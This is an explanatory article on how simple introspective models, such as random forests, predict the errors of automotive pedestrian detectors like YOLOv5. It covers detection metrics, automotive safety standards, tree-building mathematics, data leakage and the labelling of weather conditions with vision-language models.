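# Explaining the Safety of Automotive Neural Networks with Simple Introspective Models

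## Why can a car's neural network not be checked like ordinary software?

In the safety assessment of automated driving, an introspective model is a small statistical model that predicts when a much larger model will make mistakes. The larger model is usually a deep neural network that finds pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in camera images. Engineers call it a black-box model because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. The introspective model uses factors, which are conditions that people can name and measure, such as the distance to a pedestrian, how much of the pedestrian a parked van hides, and whether there is fog. If it predicts the network's errors well, engineers can learn where the network is weak without understanding its internal computation.

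Engineers can check conventional car software directly by reading the code and tracing each part back to a requirement. This method fails for a detector, partly because of what a detector produces and what counts as an error.

### What a detector outputs, and when it is wrong

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (pedestrian, car, cyclist) and a confidence score. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which Joseph Redmon and colleagues proposed in 2016 and which produces all its boxes in a single pass through the network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the format. Each box consists of five numbers: two for its centre, two for its width and height, and one that expresses confidence that the box contains an object at all. The network also outputs, for every class, the probability that the object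 belongs to that class, given that there is an object. The final score is a product:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{class} \mid \text{object}) \times P(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}(\text{predicted box}, \text{true box})$$

The last term measures how well the predicted box fits the true one. No true box is available on the road, so the network's own confidence number replaces the last two terms, which the network learned to estimate in training. Much of the work on introspective models concerns YOLOv5, which is now an older version. *YOLO26* (2025) compares the YOLO26 model with earlier versions going back to YOLOv5.

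Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a softmax score of 0.9 should not be read as a 90% chance that the detector is right. A network obtains this common type of score by scaling its raw class outputs so that they sum to one. They argue that softmax presumes a fixed set of classes, while a real road can contain things that belong to none of them. When electric scooters appeared, many data sets had no class for them, and a detector would generally have labelled the riders as pedestrians.

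To score a detector, people first draw the correct boxes by hand (the "ground truth") and then compare. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, or IoU, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) gives as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector places a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 3,000 square pixels and the union is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a common threshold of 0.5, the detection is a true positive. If the pedestrian is much farther away and the true box is only 8 pixels by 20, the same 10-pixel error leaves no overlap. The detector's box then counts as a false positive, a detection that matches no object, and the pedestrian counts as a false negative, an object the detector missed. Distance can therefore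 raise the error count just because of how IoU is calculated, and this may contribute to the result when a study reports that distance predicts errors.

Two ratios summarise the counts, as *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) sets out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector reports 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, precision is 0.89 and recall is 0.80. Neither ratio uses true negatives, since an image has no natural count of places where a pedestrian is absent. Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold for counting a box. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains that raising this threshold removes false alarms but adds misses. Whether a pedestrian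 counts as missed therefore depends on two thresholds that people chose.

Developers usually compress these figures further into mean average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over classes. It helps rank detectors, but it is nearly useless on its own for assessing safety, because the 20 missed pedestrians in the example could be scattered at random or could all be people crossing at dusk, and the ratio would be the same. Abrecht and colleagues similarly criticize average metrics in general for weighting distant objects the same as near ones, and note that a test set full of large, unobstructed objects hides poor results on difficult ones.

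### Code review without code to review

The established standard for software in cars is ISO 26262, which covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through its software part requirement by requirement to see how much still applies to learned software. The standard relies on rigorous development rather than on measuring the error rate. Salay and Czarnecki describe the underlying principle roughly as the idea that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

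In rigorous development, engineers list hazards, set a safety goal for each, break the goals down into functional, technical and finally software requirements, and write code to meet them, checking every step. The result goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a conventional emergency braking system, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the time to collision with a limit, and trace it back to a requirement and then to a hazard.

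A detector has no equivalent of that line. *YOLOv5 vs YOLOv7*, a comparison by YOLOv5's developer, Ultralytics, lists five sizes of YOLOv5 with between 1.9 and 86.7 million parameters, the learned numbers (mostly weights) that determine the network's output. A reviewer can read these numbers, but no single one determines how the network detects pedestrians at dusk. Training adjusted them all together until the output fitted the examples, so designers did not choose most of the features that the network extracts from an image, and people can rarely interpret them.

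Salay and Czarnecki see two obstacles. A neural network's implementation is unreadable, which rules out inspections and walkthroughs. Even before implementation, nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers train a network on example images for that reason, but the images do not replace a specification, because they include only some of the potentially infinite cases it would cover.

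They also tried to put numbers on the damage, by counting which of the standard's recommended methods stay usable and weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation, a combination that they did not score, so its position is presumably worse than either row. (The percentages count methods. They do not measure how many faults each method would have found.)

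Despite the 97%, testing alone is not enough, because without insight into the network it measures only how often the network errs on the images tested. Abrecht and colleagues count incomprehensibility as a safety concern in its own right because it leaves engineers with little beyond statistical tests of a black box. They add that two networks can perform equally well by the measure used in training and still have quite different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

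Salay and Czarnecki remark that a person who could follow the logic of a pedestrian classifier would spot bad reasoning even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on pedestrians. This suggests a way to check neural networks, but they lack logic that a person can follow.

### From dusk to collision: the chain in ISO 21448

A detector can miss a pedestrian at dusk even when the camera and processor work and the software runs exactly as its developers built it. This is not a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it. The international standards organisation, ISO (2022), published ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) for hazards that arise without any fault. The standard specifically mentions machine learning as an area where such hazards matter. The 2022 edition is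 still current, though BSI's catalogue entry for the identical British text, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists it as under review.

The core of ISO 21448 is a model of cause and effect. For example, a car may be driving itself through a town at dusk when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb.

The dusk, perhaps together with the coat, is the triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of the driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Dusk does this by activating a functional insufficiency, here the detector's weakness at low contrast, which was also present at noon but had no effect then. ISO distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, such as a missing requirement that the car cope with dark clothing in fading light, from performance insufficiencies, which are limits of technical capability.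 Once active, the weakness leads to an output insufficiency, in which the detector draws no box around the pedestrian or gives the box a score below the cut-off. If no other component compensates, the car keeps its speed, which is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. The hazard is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates, here an unbraked car heading for a person. Harm occurs only if the pedestrian also cannot get out of the way and nobody brakes in time.

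A detection error may not lead to an accident. Radar might detect a pedestrian that the camera's detector missed. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, so the car behaves correctly despite the wrong output. A detection error is therefore evidence about only one step in the chain of events that could lead to an accident, and counting such errors does not by itself measure how often accidents will occur.

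The Bosch paper also extends the chain backwards, from a functional insufficiency to its source, which it calls a safety concern. It lists fourteen safety concerns, grouped under the open world in which the car drives, the data, the characteristics of the network, and its evaluation. In the dusk example, a likely source is that the training images include too few pedestrians at dusk. Another is poor labels, if the people who drew the boxes could hardly make out the pedestrians either. The paper goes this far back because very different triggering conditions can lead to the same missing box, and each may need a different remedy. An engineer therefore can't decide what to fix from a list of missed pedestrians alone, without knowing which conditions the misses share.

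ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can initiate the system's reaction. A factor that has only been shown to correlate with detection errors in a data set should therefore be called at most a potential triggering condition.

The conditions that matter depend on the operational design domain, which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". The definition from SAE, the engineers' association whose levels of driving automation the industry uses, mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as traffic and road features. A manufacturer could exclude dusk from the domain by restricting its system to full daylight. This would not fully solve the problem, because a driver might still switch the system on at dusk, and ISO also treats reasonably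 foreseeable direct misuse of this kind as a potential triggering condition.

People describe the operational design domain, the limits within which a car is supposed to be safe, in words like "rain", "junction" and "night", but the network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues stress that this description can only ever be coarse, because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite and nobody can specify them. The network's computation has to conform to these limits, but nothing in the network links the words to the pixels.

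### Modelling the performance and leaving the network alone

*Safety Assessment* (Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving the network as it is and modelling its performance with something that people can read. The network is a YOLOv5 detector, treated as a black box. The introspective models are random forests, which are collections of decision trees that pool their predictions. They are trained to predict, from selected safety-relevant features of the scene, how reliable the detector's output is, in terms of its softmax score and the errors in the position and size of its boxes. The network still does the detecting. The forest is meant to let engineers trace any decision about safety back to known and comprehensible factors, roughly as they can with code and requirements in a conventional safety case. This traceability is weaker because the forest is a statistical estimate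 of the detector's behaviour and can be wrong about it, whereas a brake's code directly determines how the brake behaves.

Kurzidem and colleagues call the forest a white-box model, and the full title of their paper refers to going from black-box to white-box. In software engineering, white-box methods examine the implementation itself, which is how Salay and Czarnecki use the term. The forest does not make the detector white-box in that sense, because it is a separate model and leaves the detector as opaque as before.

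"Introspective" is even more ambiguous, because other researchers use it to mean almost the opposite. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built a network that turns dashcam images into acceleration and steering, and a text generator that explains the network's actions in sentences such as "because the light is red". They call an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state, and a rationalisation if it justifies the behaviour after the fact. In their introspective versions, they tied the generator to the image regions that the driving network gave weight to. For comparison, they built a version that received the driving network's output but could find its own regions.

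By that definition Kurzidem's forest is not introspective, since it does not use the detector's internal state. It is not much like a rationalisation either, because anyone with labelled images can test its prediction that the detector will miss a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, concede that nobody can obtain the controller's true reasons to check an explanation against, and that the human explanations in their data (nearly 7,000 video clips) are often rationalisations by onlookers. Kurzidem and colleagues use "introspective model" to mean one that predicts a network's performance from named factors. Monitors that predict errors from the network's internal signals are a separate family, called activation monitors, with different strengths.

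People most often explain neural networks with heat maps, which colour the pixels of an image by their influence on the output. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers from Fraunhofer, Bosch, Volkswagen and many other institutions, lists this method separately from interpretable proxies, which are simpler models that stand in for a complex one. The difference matters for safety work. Suppose the map for the pedestrian at dusk highlights the area around her legs and the kerb. The reason could be the light, her dark trousers or the bumper that hides one foot, and someone has to examine each picture to decide. Kim and colleagues found the same limit in their attention maps, which narrow down the possible reasons for an action but do not show that the car slowed because the light was red. An introspective model starts with named conditions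 and measures how errors vary with each over thousands of images, but it cannot identify a condition that nobody recorded.

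## How is an introspective model built?

Most of the work in building an introspective model is making a table in which each row describes one object by its factors and records what the detector did with it. Researchers then use a standard statistical method to find patterns that link the factors to the detector's results. Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, worked out a procedure that later researchers have adopted. They ran a trained detector on annotated images, matched its boxes to the true ones, fitted a random forest to predict from the factors which objects the detector would find, and then analysed the forest. These steps are not difficult, but several choices made along the way limit what the finished model can show.

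### Choosing the factors

Ideally, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for things that could go wrong. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) describes two that could supply candidates. For CV-HAZOP, Zendel and colleagues had computer vision experts list the hazards for a generic camera system, then marked those hazards by hand in public data sets. PerCoLLECT, by Linnhoff and colleagues, is a tree of causes and effects for cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). It covers the whole path from emitting a signal to identifying an object.

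In practice, the recorded data limits the candidate factors. Both Ponn's and Kuznietsov's groups used nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, largely because it has many annotations. Some factors, such as occlusion and time of day, come with the data. The researchers calculated others, such as distance, from the recorded positions of the car and the object.

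Ponn and colleagues identified 22 factors and acknowledge that the list is incomplete. The list includes glare, but the images contain no very strong glare, so the weak influence they measured is poor evidence about driving into a low sun. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) found that their own introspective model lacked one factor, fog density.

Overlapping factors cause a different problem. If "night" and "time of day" carry the same information, the model can use either, so the importance it gives each becomes arbitrary. Ponn and colleagues therefore fitted a separate forest for each factor to predict it from the other 21. If the forest predicted a factor well, they removed that factor, unless the main model's accuracy then fell by more than 5%. They removed "night", for example, because the time of day already covered it. After this step, 15 factors remained.

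### From boxes to the introspective data set

The detector now runs on images that it did not see in training. Ponn and colleagues used 36,000 images, ignored boxes with a confidence score below 30% and objects more than 50 m away, and counted an object as detected if a box of the right class overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. The result is an introspective data set, here with about 126,000 rows. Three invented rows show the format:

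| Distance | Hidden | Rain | Time | Missed? | Box shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0% | no | 14:10 | no | 3 pixels |
| 41 m | 60% | no | 20:45 | yes | none |
| 35 m | 10% | yes | 22:30 | no | 6 pixels |

The last two columns are possible target variables, and engineers have to choose the one that suits the hazard. Under Ponn's rule, "missed" also includes a bus that the detector located correctly but called a truck, which happened to about a third of the correctly located buses. If the detector drew one box around a group of pedestrians, some or all of them could also count as missed. Either error matters much less to a braking system than failing to detect anything where a person is standing.

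A numerical target, such as the box shift that Kurzidem and colleagues modelled for YOLOv5, keeps differences that a yes/no target discards. For example, a box that is 2 pixels off and one that is 12 pixels off may both count as detections. However, a missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no shift, so the data exclude the worst failures. The matching rule excludes more of them. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, a box of the same size can move only about 13 pixels sideways before the IoU falls below 0.5 and the detection counts as a miss. The data therefore contain no larger sideways shift for that pedestrian, and a low predicted shift does not mean that the detector will find the person.

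False positives are harder to describe than misses. When the detector reports a pedestrian where there is none, annotators have no real object whose posture, age group or occlusion they could record. Ponn and colleagues left false positives out for this reason. Kuznietsov and colleagues fitted a separate forest for them, with the detector's boxes as rows, but the only object factors they had were the distance, size and orientation of the predicted box, though scene-wide factors such as rain and time of day are still available. All three box factors come from the detector under assessment, and the predicted distance is itself part of the error because no pedestrian is there.

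Another option is to use whole images as rows. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, called an image correct if its F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, was above 0.8:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

If the detector finds the only car in an image but also reports a second one that doesn't exist, the score is 2/3 and the image counts as incorrect. The table therefore includes false alarms, but the model can no longer distinguish them from misses.

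### How a decision tree chooses a split

A decision tree divides the rows into smaller and smaller groups by conditions such as "distance over 30 m". The fitting algorithm finds each condition by brute force. It tries the possible cut-offs for every factor and keeps the one that best separates missed objects from detected ones. For a yes/no target, a common measure of how mixed a group is, and the one used here, is the Gini impurity:

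$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the share of objects in the group that the detector missed. *G* is the probability that, of two objects drawn at random from the group with replacement, the detector found one and missed the other. *G* is 0 if the detector found all of the objects or none, and is highest, at 0.5, if it found exactly half.

Take an invented data set of 1,000 pedestrians, of whom the detector misses 200. The impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Of the 300 pedestrians beyond 30 m, the detector misses 150, which gives an impurity of 0.5. Of the 700 nearer ones it misses 50, which gives about 0.133. The algorithm weights each group by its size:

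$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.133 \approx 0.243$$

Splitting on distance lowers the impurity from 0.32 to about 0.243. Suppose the detector misses 50 of the 200 pedestrians in rain and 150 of the 800 in dry weather. Splitting on rain would lower the impurity only to 0.319, so the algorithm chooses distance.

The distance split does not improve accuracy, though. A model that always predicts "detected" is right for 800 of the 1,000 pedestrians. After the split, the tree is right for 650 of the near pedestrians and for 150 of the far ones, whichever answer it gives for the far group, so the total is still 800. The split does lower the Gini impurity, because it isolates a group in which the detector fails half the time.

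The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. Among the 300 distant pedestrians, suppose that 120 are more than half hidden and that the detector misses 96 of them. It misses 54 of the other 180. Splitting on occlusion lowers the impurity of this group from 0.5 to 0.38, and the tree now has three leaves:

| Leaf | Pedestrians | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | 700 | 50 | 7% |
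| Over 30 m, at most half hidden | 180 | 54 | 30% |
| Over 30 m, more than half hidden | 120 | 96 | 80% |

An engineer can read the path to the last leaf as a rule: "If a pedestrian is more than 30 m away and more than half hidden, the detector misses that pedestrian in 80% of cases." The tree predicts a miss in this leaf and a detection in the other two. It is now right for 872 pedestrians but still predicts only 96 of the 200 misses. To catch more misses, an engineer can instead flag every leaf in which the detector misses more than, say, 25% of pedestrians. That flags all 300 distant pedestrians, including 150 of the 200 misses and 150 pedestrians whom the detector finds.

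For a numerical target the procedure is the same, but variance takes the place of Gini impurity, and each leaf predicts the average of its rows. The algorithm looks for the split with the largest reduction

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Var}(\text{all}) - \frac{n_1}{n}\mathrm{Var}(\text{group 1}) - \frac{n_2}{n}\mathrm{Var}(\text{group 2})$$

where the *n*s are the numbers of rows. Suppose the boxes of two fully visible pedestrians are off by 2 and 4 pixels, and those of two partly hidden ones by 10 and 12. The variance of all four shifts is 17. Within each pair it is 1, so a split on occlusion reduces it by 16, and the leaves predict shifts of 3 and 11 pixels. The two criteria are close relatives. If "missed" is written as 1 and "detected" as 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), exactly half the Gini impurity, and both criteria choose the same splits.

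### From one tree to many

A single tree is unstable. The algorithm never revises an earlier split, so if distance and box size are almost equally good for the first split, changing a few rows of data can change which one is chosen and everything below it.

A random forest reduces this instability by combining many decision trees, perhaps several hundred. The algorithm builds each tree from a new sample of rows drawn with replacement, which on average contains about 63% of the distinct rows, and considers only a random selection of the factors at every split. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel when the forest averages their predictions or takes a majority vote.

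Boosting builds trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones. For the invented pedestrians, the simplest form of boosting starts by predicting a 20% chance of a miss for everyone. This is 30 percentage points too low for pedestrians beyond 30 m and about 13 too high for the rest. A small tree fitted to these errors would split on distance. The algorithm adds only a fraction of the tree's correction, for instance a tenth, which raises the prediction for distant pedestrians to 23%. It then fits the next tree to the remaining errors and repeats this for many rounds.

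With both methods, an engineer can no longer follow a single path to explain a prediction, because each prediction depends on hundreds of paths. Ponn and colleagues compared all three methods on a detector called RetinaNet. The single tree correctly predicted whether RetinaNet would find an object for 77.3% of the objects, boosting for 81.4% and the forest for 82.8%. RetinaNet found about 69% of the objects in the test data, so a model that always predicted "detected" would be right about 69% of the time. The single tree improves on that by about 8 percentage points and the forest by about 14.

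### Testing on unseen scenes

These percentages come from images that the researchers held back from fitting, because a large enough tree can memorise the data it is fitted to. With driving data, it also matters which images are held back. Ponn and colleagues used one image per second from each camera, so a pedestrian waiting at a kerb can fill up to 20 rows of the table with nearly the same distance, occlusion and light, and often the same result. If some of these rows are used for fitting and others for testing, the model can score well by recognising the pedestrian. The test score would then be a poor guide to how the model performs on a new street.

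Weather records make this worse in the data that Kuznietsov and colleagues analysed, because the weather values stay constant throughout each scene. About 6,000 samples therefore contain only 150 separate weather observations, and a particular combination of temperature, humidity and air pressure can almost identify the scene. If the same scene appears in both the training and test sets, the model can learn, for example, that the detector did badly at 27.3°C and 74% humidity, and predict the test samples correctly even though neither value had anything to do with the errors.

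The remedy is to assign each scene entirely to either the fitting data or the test data. Ponn and colleagues split the detector's data by scene. They used about 60% of the scenes to train it, 5% to detect overfitting, and the remaining 35% for the introspective data set. But they then split that data set by image, with 70% for fitting and 30% for testing, so neighbouring images from one scene can appear in both parts. The six cameras' fields of view also overlap, so even the same object at the same moment could appear in both. Their accuracy figures are therefore probably somewhat too high. The forest's lead over the single tree may also be too large, because a forest of deep trees has more capacity to memorise scenes. They give no figures for a split by scene, which would show the size of the effect.

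The introspective model is worth interpreting if it clearly beats the trivial prediction on new scenes. Engineers interpret a single tree by following the paths to the leaves with the highest share of misses. For a forest or a boosted model, researchers usually compute SHAP values, which measure how far each factor moves a prediction away from the average.

### Where the factor labels come from

Everything so far assumes that the factor columns are correct, and how far this holds depends on their source.

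In a simulator, the factors are exact because they are the settings that produced the image. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues generated scenes in the game *Grand Theft Auto V* by setting the weather (14 kinds), the time of day, and each car's model (14 options), colour, heading and position. Unless the user specifies otherwise, their software picks each setting at random from its full range, so snow is as common as sunshine and, unlike in real traffic, is not linked to particular streets or hours. The drawback is that the game's rain may differ from real rain, so a weakness the detector shows in one may not exist in the other. Users can also vary only what the game lets them control.

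Annotations on recorded drives describe real conditions, but often coarsely. The occlusion label in nuScenes has four levels and measures how much of an object is visible across all the camera images taken at the same moment. A pedestrian split between the images of two neighboring cameras could therefore count as fully visible, although a detector that works on single images never receives an image of the whole person.

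Records from the nearest weather station add measurements that annotators could not estimate, such as visibility in kilometres. They may not match the scene exactly, because rain and cloud can differ within a few kilometres. The records also show that the data set covers a narrow range of weather. The lowest visibility Kuznietsov and colleagues found was 6.3 km, while fog usually means visibility below 0.5 km. The temperature never fell below 21.7°C, and precipitation never exceeded 3.4 mm per hour, well below the 6 mm at which heavy rain begins. An introspective model fitted to these scenes therefore cannot be used to detect an effect of fog or snow.

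Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, could label far more data at little cost. Sural, Naren and Rajkumar (2024), in *ContextVLM*, tested two such models on 1,467 images they had annotated by hand for 24 conditions, from "foggy" to "tunnel". The better model reached 93% accuracy without training on the task. But most conditions are absent from any one image, so a model can get many answers right by answering no. When the better model answered yes, it was right 84% of the time, and 80% of the time on the images from nuScenes.

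An error rate of this size shrinks the effects that an introspective model measures. Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in rain and 10% in dry weather. If one in five images labelled "rain" is actually dry, the measured rate for rain falls to 34%.

Random label errors like these would mostly make a factor look less important than it is, but vision-language models' errors are concentrated in particular conditions. In further tests by Sural and colleagues, answers to whether it was raining were correct for 92% of images from rainy days and dusk, but for only 76% from snowy days and 69% from nights with rain or snow. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, which recognised every snowy highway scene but mistook some rainy ones for clear when the signs of rain were faint.

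The most detailed figures come from Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*. They took 800 images from a data set recorded in northern Europe, 100 for each combination of weather and time of day, and compared the existing labels with those from three models. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| Weather | Correct by day | Correct at night |
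|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The answer "fog" counted as correct for either density, so the 9% means that the model missed almost all the light fog at night. The other two models did worse, at 4% and 5%. All three are small, and larger ones may do better. This failure matters because the effect of light fog on a detector at night is much less obvious than the effect of dense fog, so an introspective model would be more useful there. If the labelling model labels these images as clear weather, the detector's misses in light fog will count as misses on clear nights, and a decision tree will tend to split on darkness even though the fog was at least partly responsible.

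Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Qwen3-VL-8B classified 53 of the 200 images labelled "clear" as "snow", and in 47 of those it also classified the road as snow-covered. It had apparently counted snow on the ground, while the annotators meant snow in the air. The labelling prompt in *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a data set of rare driving situations, explicitly includes conditions on the ground. An image counts as rainy if rain is falling, the road is wet and reflective, there are puddles or the wipers are on, so the label can apply when no rain is falling. Either definition can be useful, since reflections and falling drops may both disturb a detector, but they are different factors, and a result about "rain" from one data set need not hold in another.

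Engineers using such labels should check them against hand-made ones separately for each condition, by day and by night, as Yoo and colleagues did. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 63% of the time on average across all eight groups, so anyone who looked only at the average would miss the 9%.

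## What did the random forest model of a YOLOv5 detector show?

Two studies led by Iwo Kurzidem at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) applied the idea. In the first, a six-page workshop paper from 2022, Kurzidem and colleagues trained random forests to predict three aspects of YOLOv5's output and found that the forests were reliable only under restricted conditions. In the follow-up, published in *AI for Safety*, Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) used the weaknesses of an introspective model as clues in a safety analysis and found a factor that the model lacked. Both abstracts describe these results without error figures, sample sizes or a full list of factors, so they show what kind of result the method produces but not how large the effects are.

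### Score, centre shift and size shift

The softmax score, one of the three targets, determines whether the rest of the car receives the box at all, because the system discards boxes below the cut-off. A forest that predicts scores from distance, light and similar factors could therefore tell engineers where pedestrians are likely to fall below the cut-off. But it would be predicting the detector's confidence, and Fraunhofer IKS's *Artificial intelligence*, a web page about the institute's research, warns that modern deep networks are often too certain in their predictions. (The term "softmax score" is slightly odd here, because the standard version of YOLOv5 scores each class separately and its scores need not sum to one. It presumably means the confidence that the detector reports.)

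The centre shift is the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, and the size shift is the difference between the two boxes' dimensions. The abstract gives no formula for either. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022), which also measured YOLOv5's box errors, divided the coordinates by the image's width and height and took the mean squared error. It used only the predicted box with the highest IoU for each person.

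Box errors matter because a car can use the box to work out where a pedestrian is. Lyssenko (2021), in *Instance Segmentation in CARLA*, notes that the best earlier method used bounding boxes to determine a pedestrian's distance, and looks for something more accurate in crowds. The simplest calculation assumes a typical body height *H* and compares it with the height *h* of the box in pixels:

$$Z = \frac{f H}{h}$$

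Here *Z* is the distance and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000 and a pedestrian 1.7 m tall, a box 85 pixels high gives a distance of 20 m. If the detector draws the box 10 pixels too short, the distance comes out as 22.7 m. A car at 50 km/h covers the extra 2.7 m in about 0.2 seconds, so it would start to brake that much too late. For a pedestrian at 40 m, the same error gives a distance of 52 m. A box that is too tall makes the car brake early, which is usually less dangerous, so a target that records only the size of the error doesn't capture this difference in danger.

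A sideways shift of the centre moves the pedestrian's estimated position across the road. The error in metres is *Z* times the shift in pixels, divided by *f*, so 10 pixels correspond to 20 cm at a distance of 20 m and 40 cm at 40 m. The error can affect whether the car places the pedestrian in its lane or beside it, and how much room it leaves when it steers past.

Even small size errors matter if the car estimates the time to collision from how fast the box grows:

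$$\tau = \frac{h}{dh/dt}$$

Suppose the car is 20 m from the pedestrian and still travelling at 50 km/h. A tenth of a second later, the true box has grown from 85 to about 91 pixels, which gives a time to collision of about 1.4 seconds. If the detector draws the second box 3 pixels too short, the box appears to grow only about half as fast and the estimate rises to 2.6 seconds. Averaging over more images reduces this error but takes time.

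### Why "reliable for small offsets" is a serious limitation

Kurzidem and colleagues report that the forests predicted the softmax score reliably only within certain constraints, which the abstract does not name. The forests' practical value depends on what those constraints are. If they limit the factors, for instance to pedestrians within 30 m in daylight, engineers can tell in advance where to rely on the forest. If predictions are reliable only when the detector reports a high score, engineers can't tell whether a prediction is reliable until they have run the detector.

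For both kinds of shift, the predictions were reliable only for small offsets, but large offsets are more dangerous. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, a detector may draw its box around only the upper half of the body. For the pedestrian at 20 m, the box is then about 42 pixels high instead of 85, and the formula gives a distance of 40 m. This box has an IoU of 0.5, so it still counts as a detection by the usual rule, and a count of missed pedestrians would not include this pedestrian.

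This kind of weakness can be expected in a random forest because each leaf predicts an average and large shifts are usually rare. In an invented example, a leaf contains 100 pedestrians, and the size shift is 3 pixels for 95 of them and 30 pixels for the other five. The leaf predicts 4.35 pixels for all of them. Its average error is only about 2.6 pixels, but the prediction is more than 25 pixels too low for the five pedestrians who matter most. More trees would not help if no recorded factor separates those five from the rest. A forest also cannot predict a shift larger than the largest one in the data used for fitting, and the rule for matching boxes has already removed the worst cases from that data. The abstract does not specify which of these causes applied.

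"Reliable for small offsets" could also mean either that the forest is accurate when the *actual* shift is small or that engineers can trust it when the *predicted* shift is small. Only the second would be useful for safety, because nobody knows the actual shift on the road. In the invented leaf, the forest predicts a shift of 4.35 pixels, which is accurate for the 95 pedestrians with small shifts but badly wrong for the other five. If the 2022 result holds only in the first sense, the actual shift could still be large when the predicted shift is small.

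Engineers could reduce this problem by changing what the forest predicts. It could report the 99th percentile of the shifts in a leaf, 30 pixels in the example, instead of the average. Or they could define a limit at which a shift becomes dangerous and have the forest predict the probability of exceeding it. Either change would make the forest warn about every pedestrian in the leaf, including the 95 whose boxes are nearly right, so the car would have to be more cautious than necessary around most of them.

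The findings also apply to only one detector, YOLOv5. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) traces the improvements from YOLOv5 to YOLOv11, but describes robustness in bad weather as an open question for deep learning detectors in general. A newer detector may make fewer large errors, but the remaining errors could be harder to predict because the random forest would have fewer examples to learn from.

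### Four checks and three places to look

In the 2023 paper, Kurzidem and colleagues again used a random forest, which they extended with boosting and multi-output regression. Where the forest predicted badly for some part of the data, they looked for the reason, because it may teach engineers something about the detector or their data.

In multi-output regression, one tree predicts several targets at once, so the algorithm needs splits that work for all of them. A common way to do this is to add up the reductions in variance, each divided by the variance of that target in the whole data set:

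$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\mathrm{Var}_k(\text{all})}$$

Without this division, a target measured in pixels would outweigh a score between 0 and 1. All targets share the same leaves, which helps a safety analysis because an engineer might find a single group of pedestrians with both low scores and boxes that are too short. With a separate tree for each target, the boundaries of that group would have differed between targets.

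The researchers examined the model in four ways:

- Performance evaluation compares the predictions with what the black-box model did. The paper does this for individual clusters of data.
- Decision tree visualisation shows the chain of conditions that leads to each cluster. An engineer can check whether the conditions make sense, and whether the cases in a leaf really resemble each other.
- The data distribution shows how many cases there are for each combination of factors. A strange result for night-time fog means little if it rests on a dozen images from one street.
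- The correlation of the input factors shows which of them occur together. If nearly all the foggy images come from early mornings, a leaf that seems to be about fog may be about low light.

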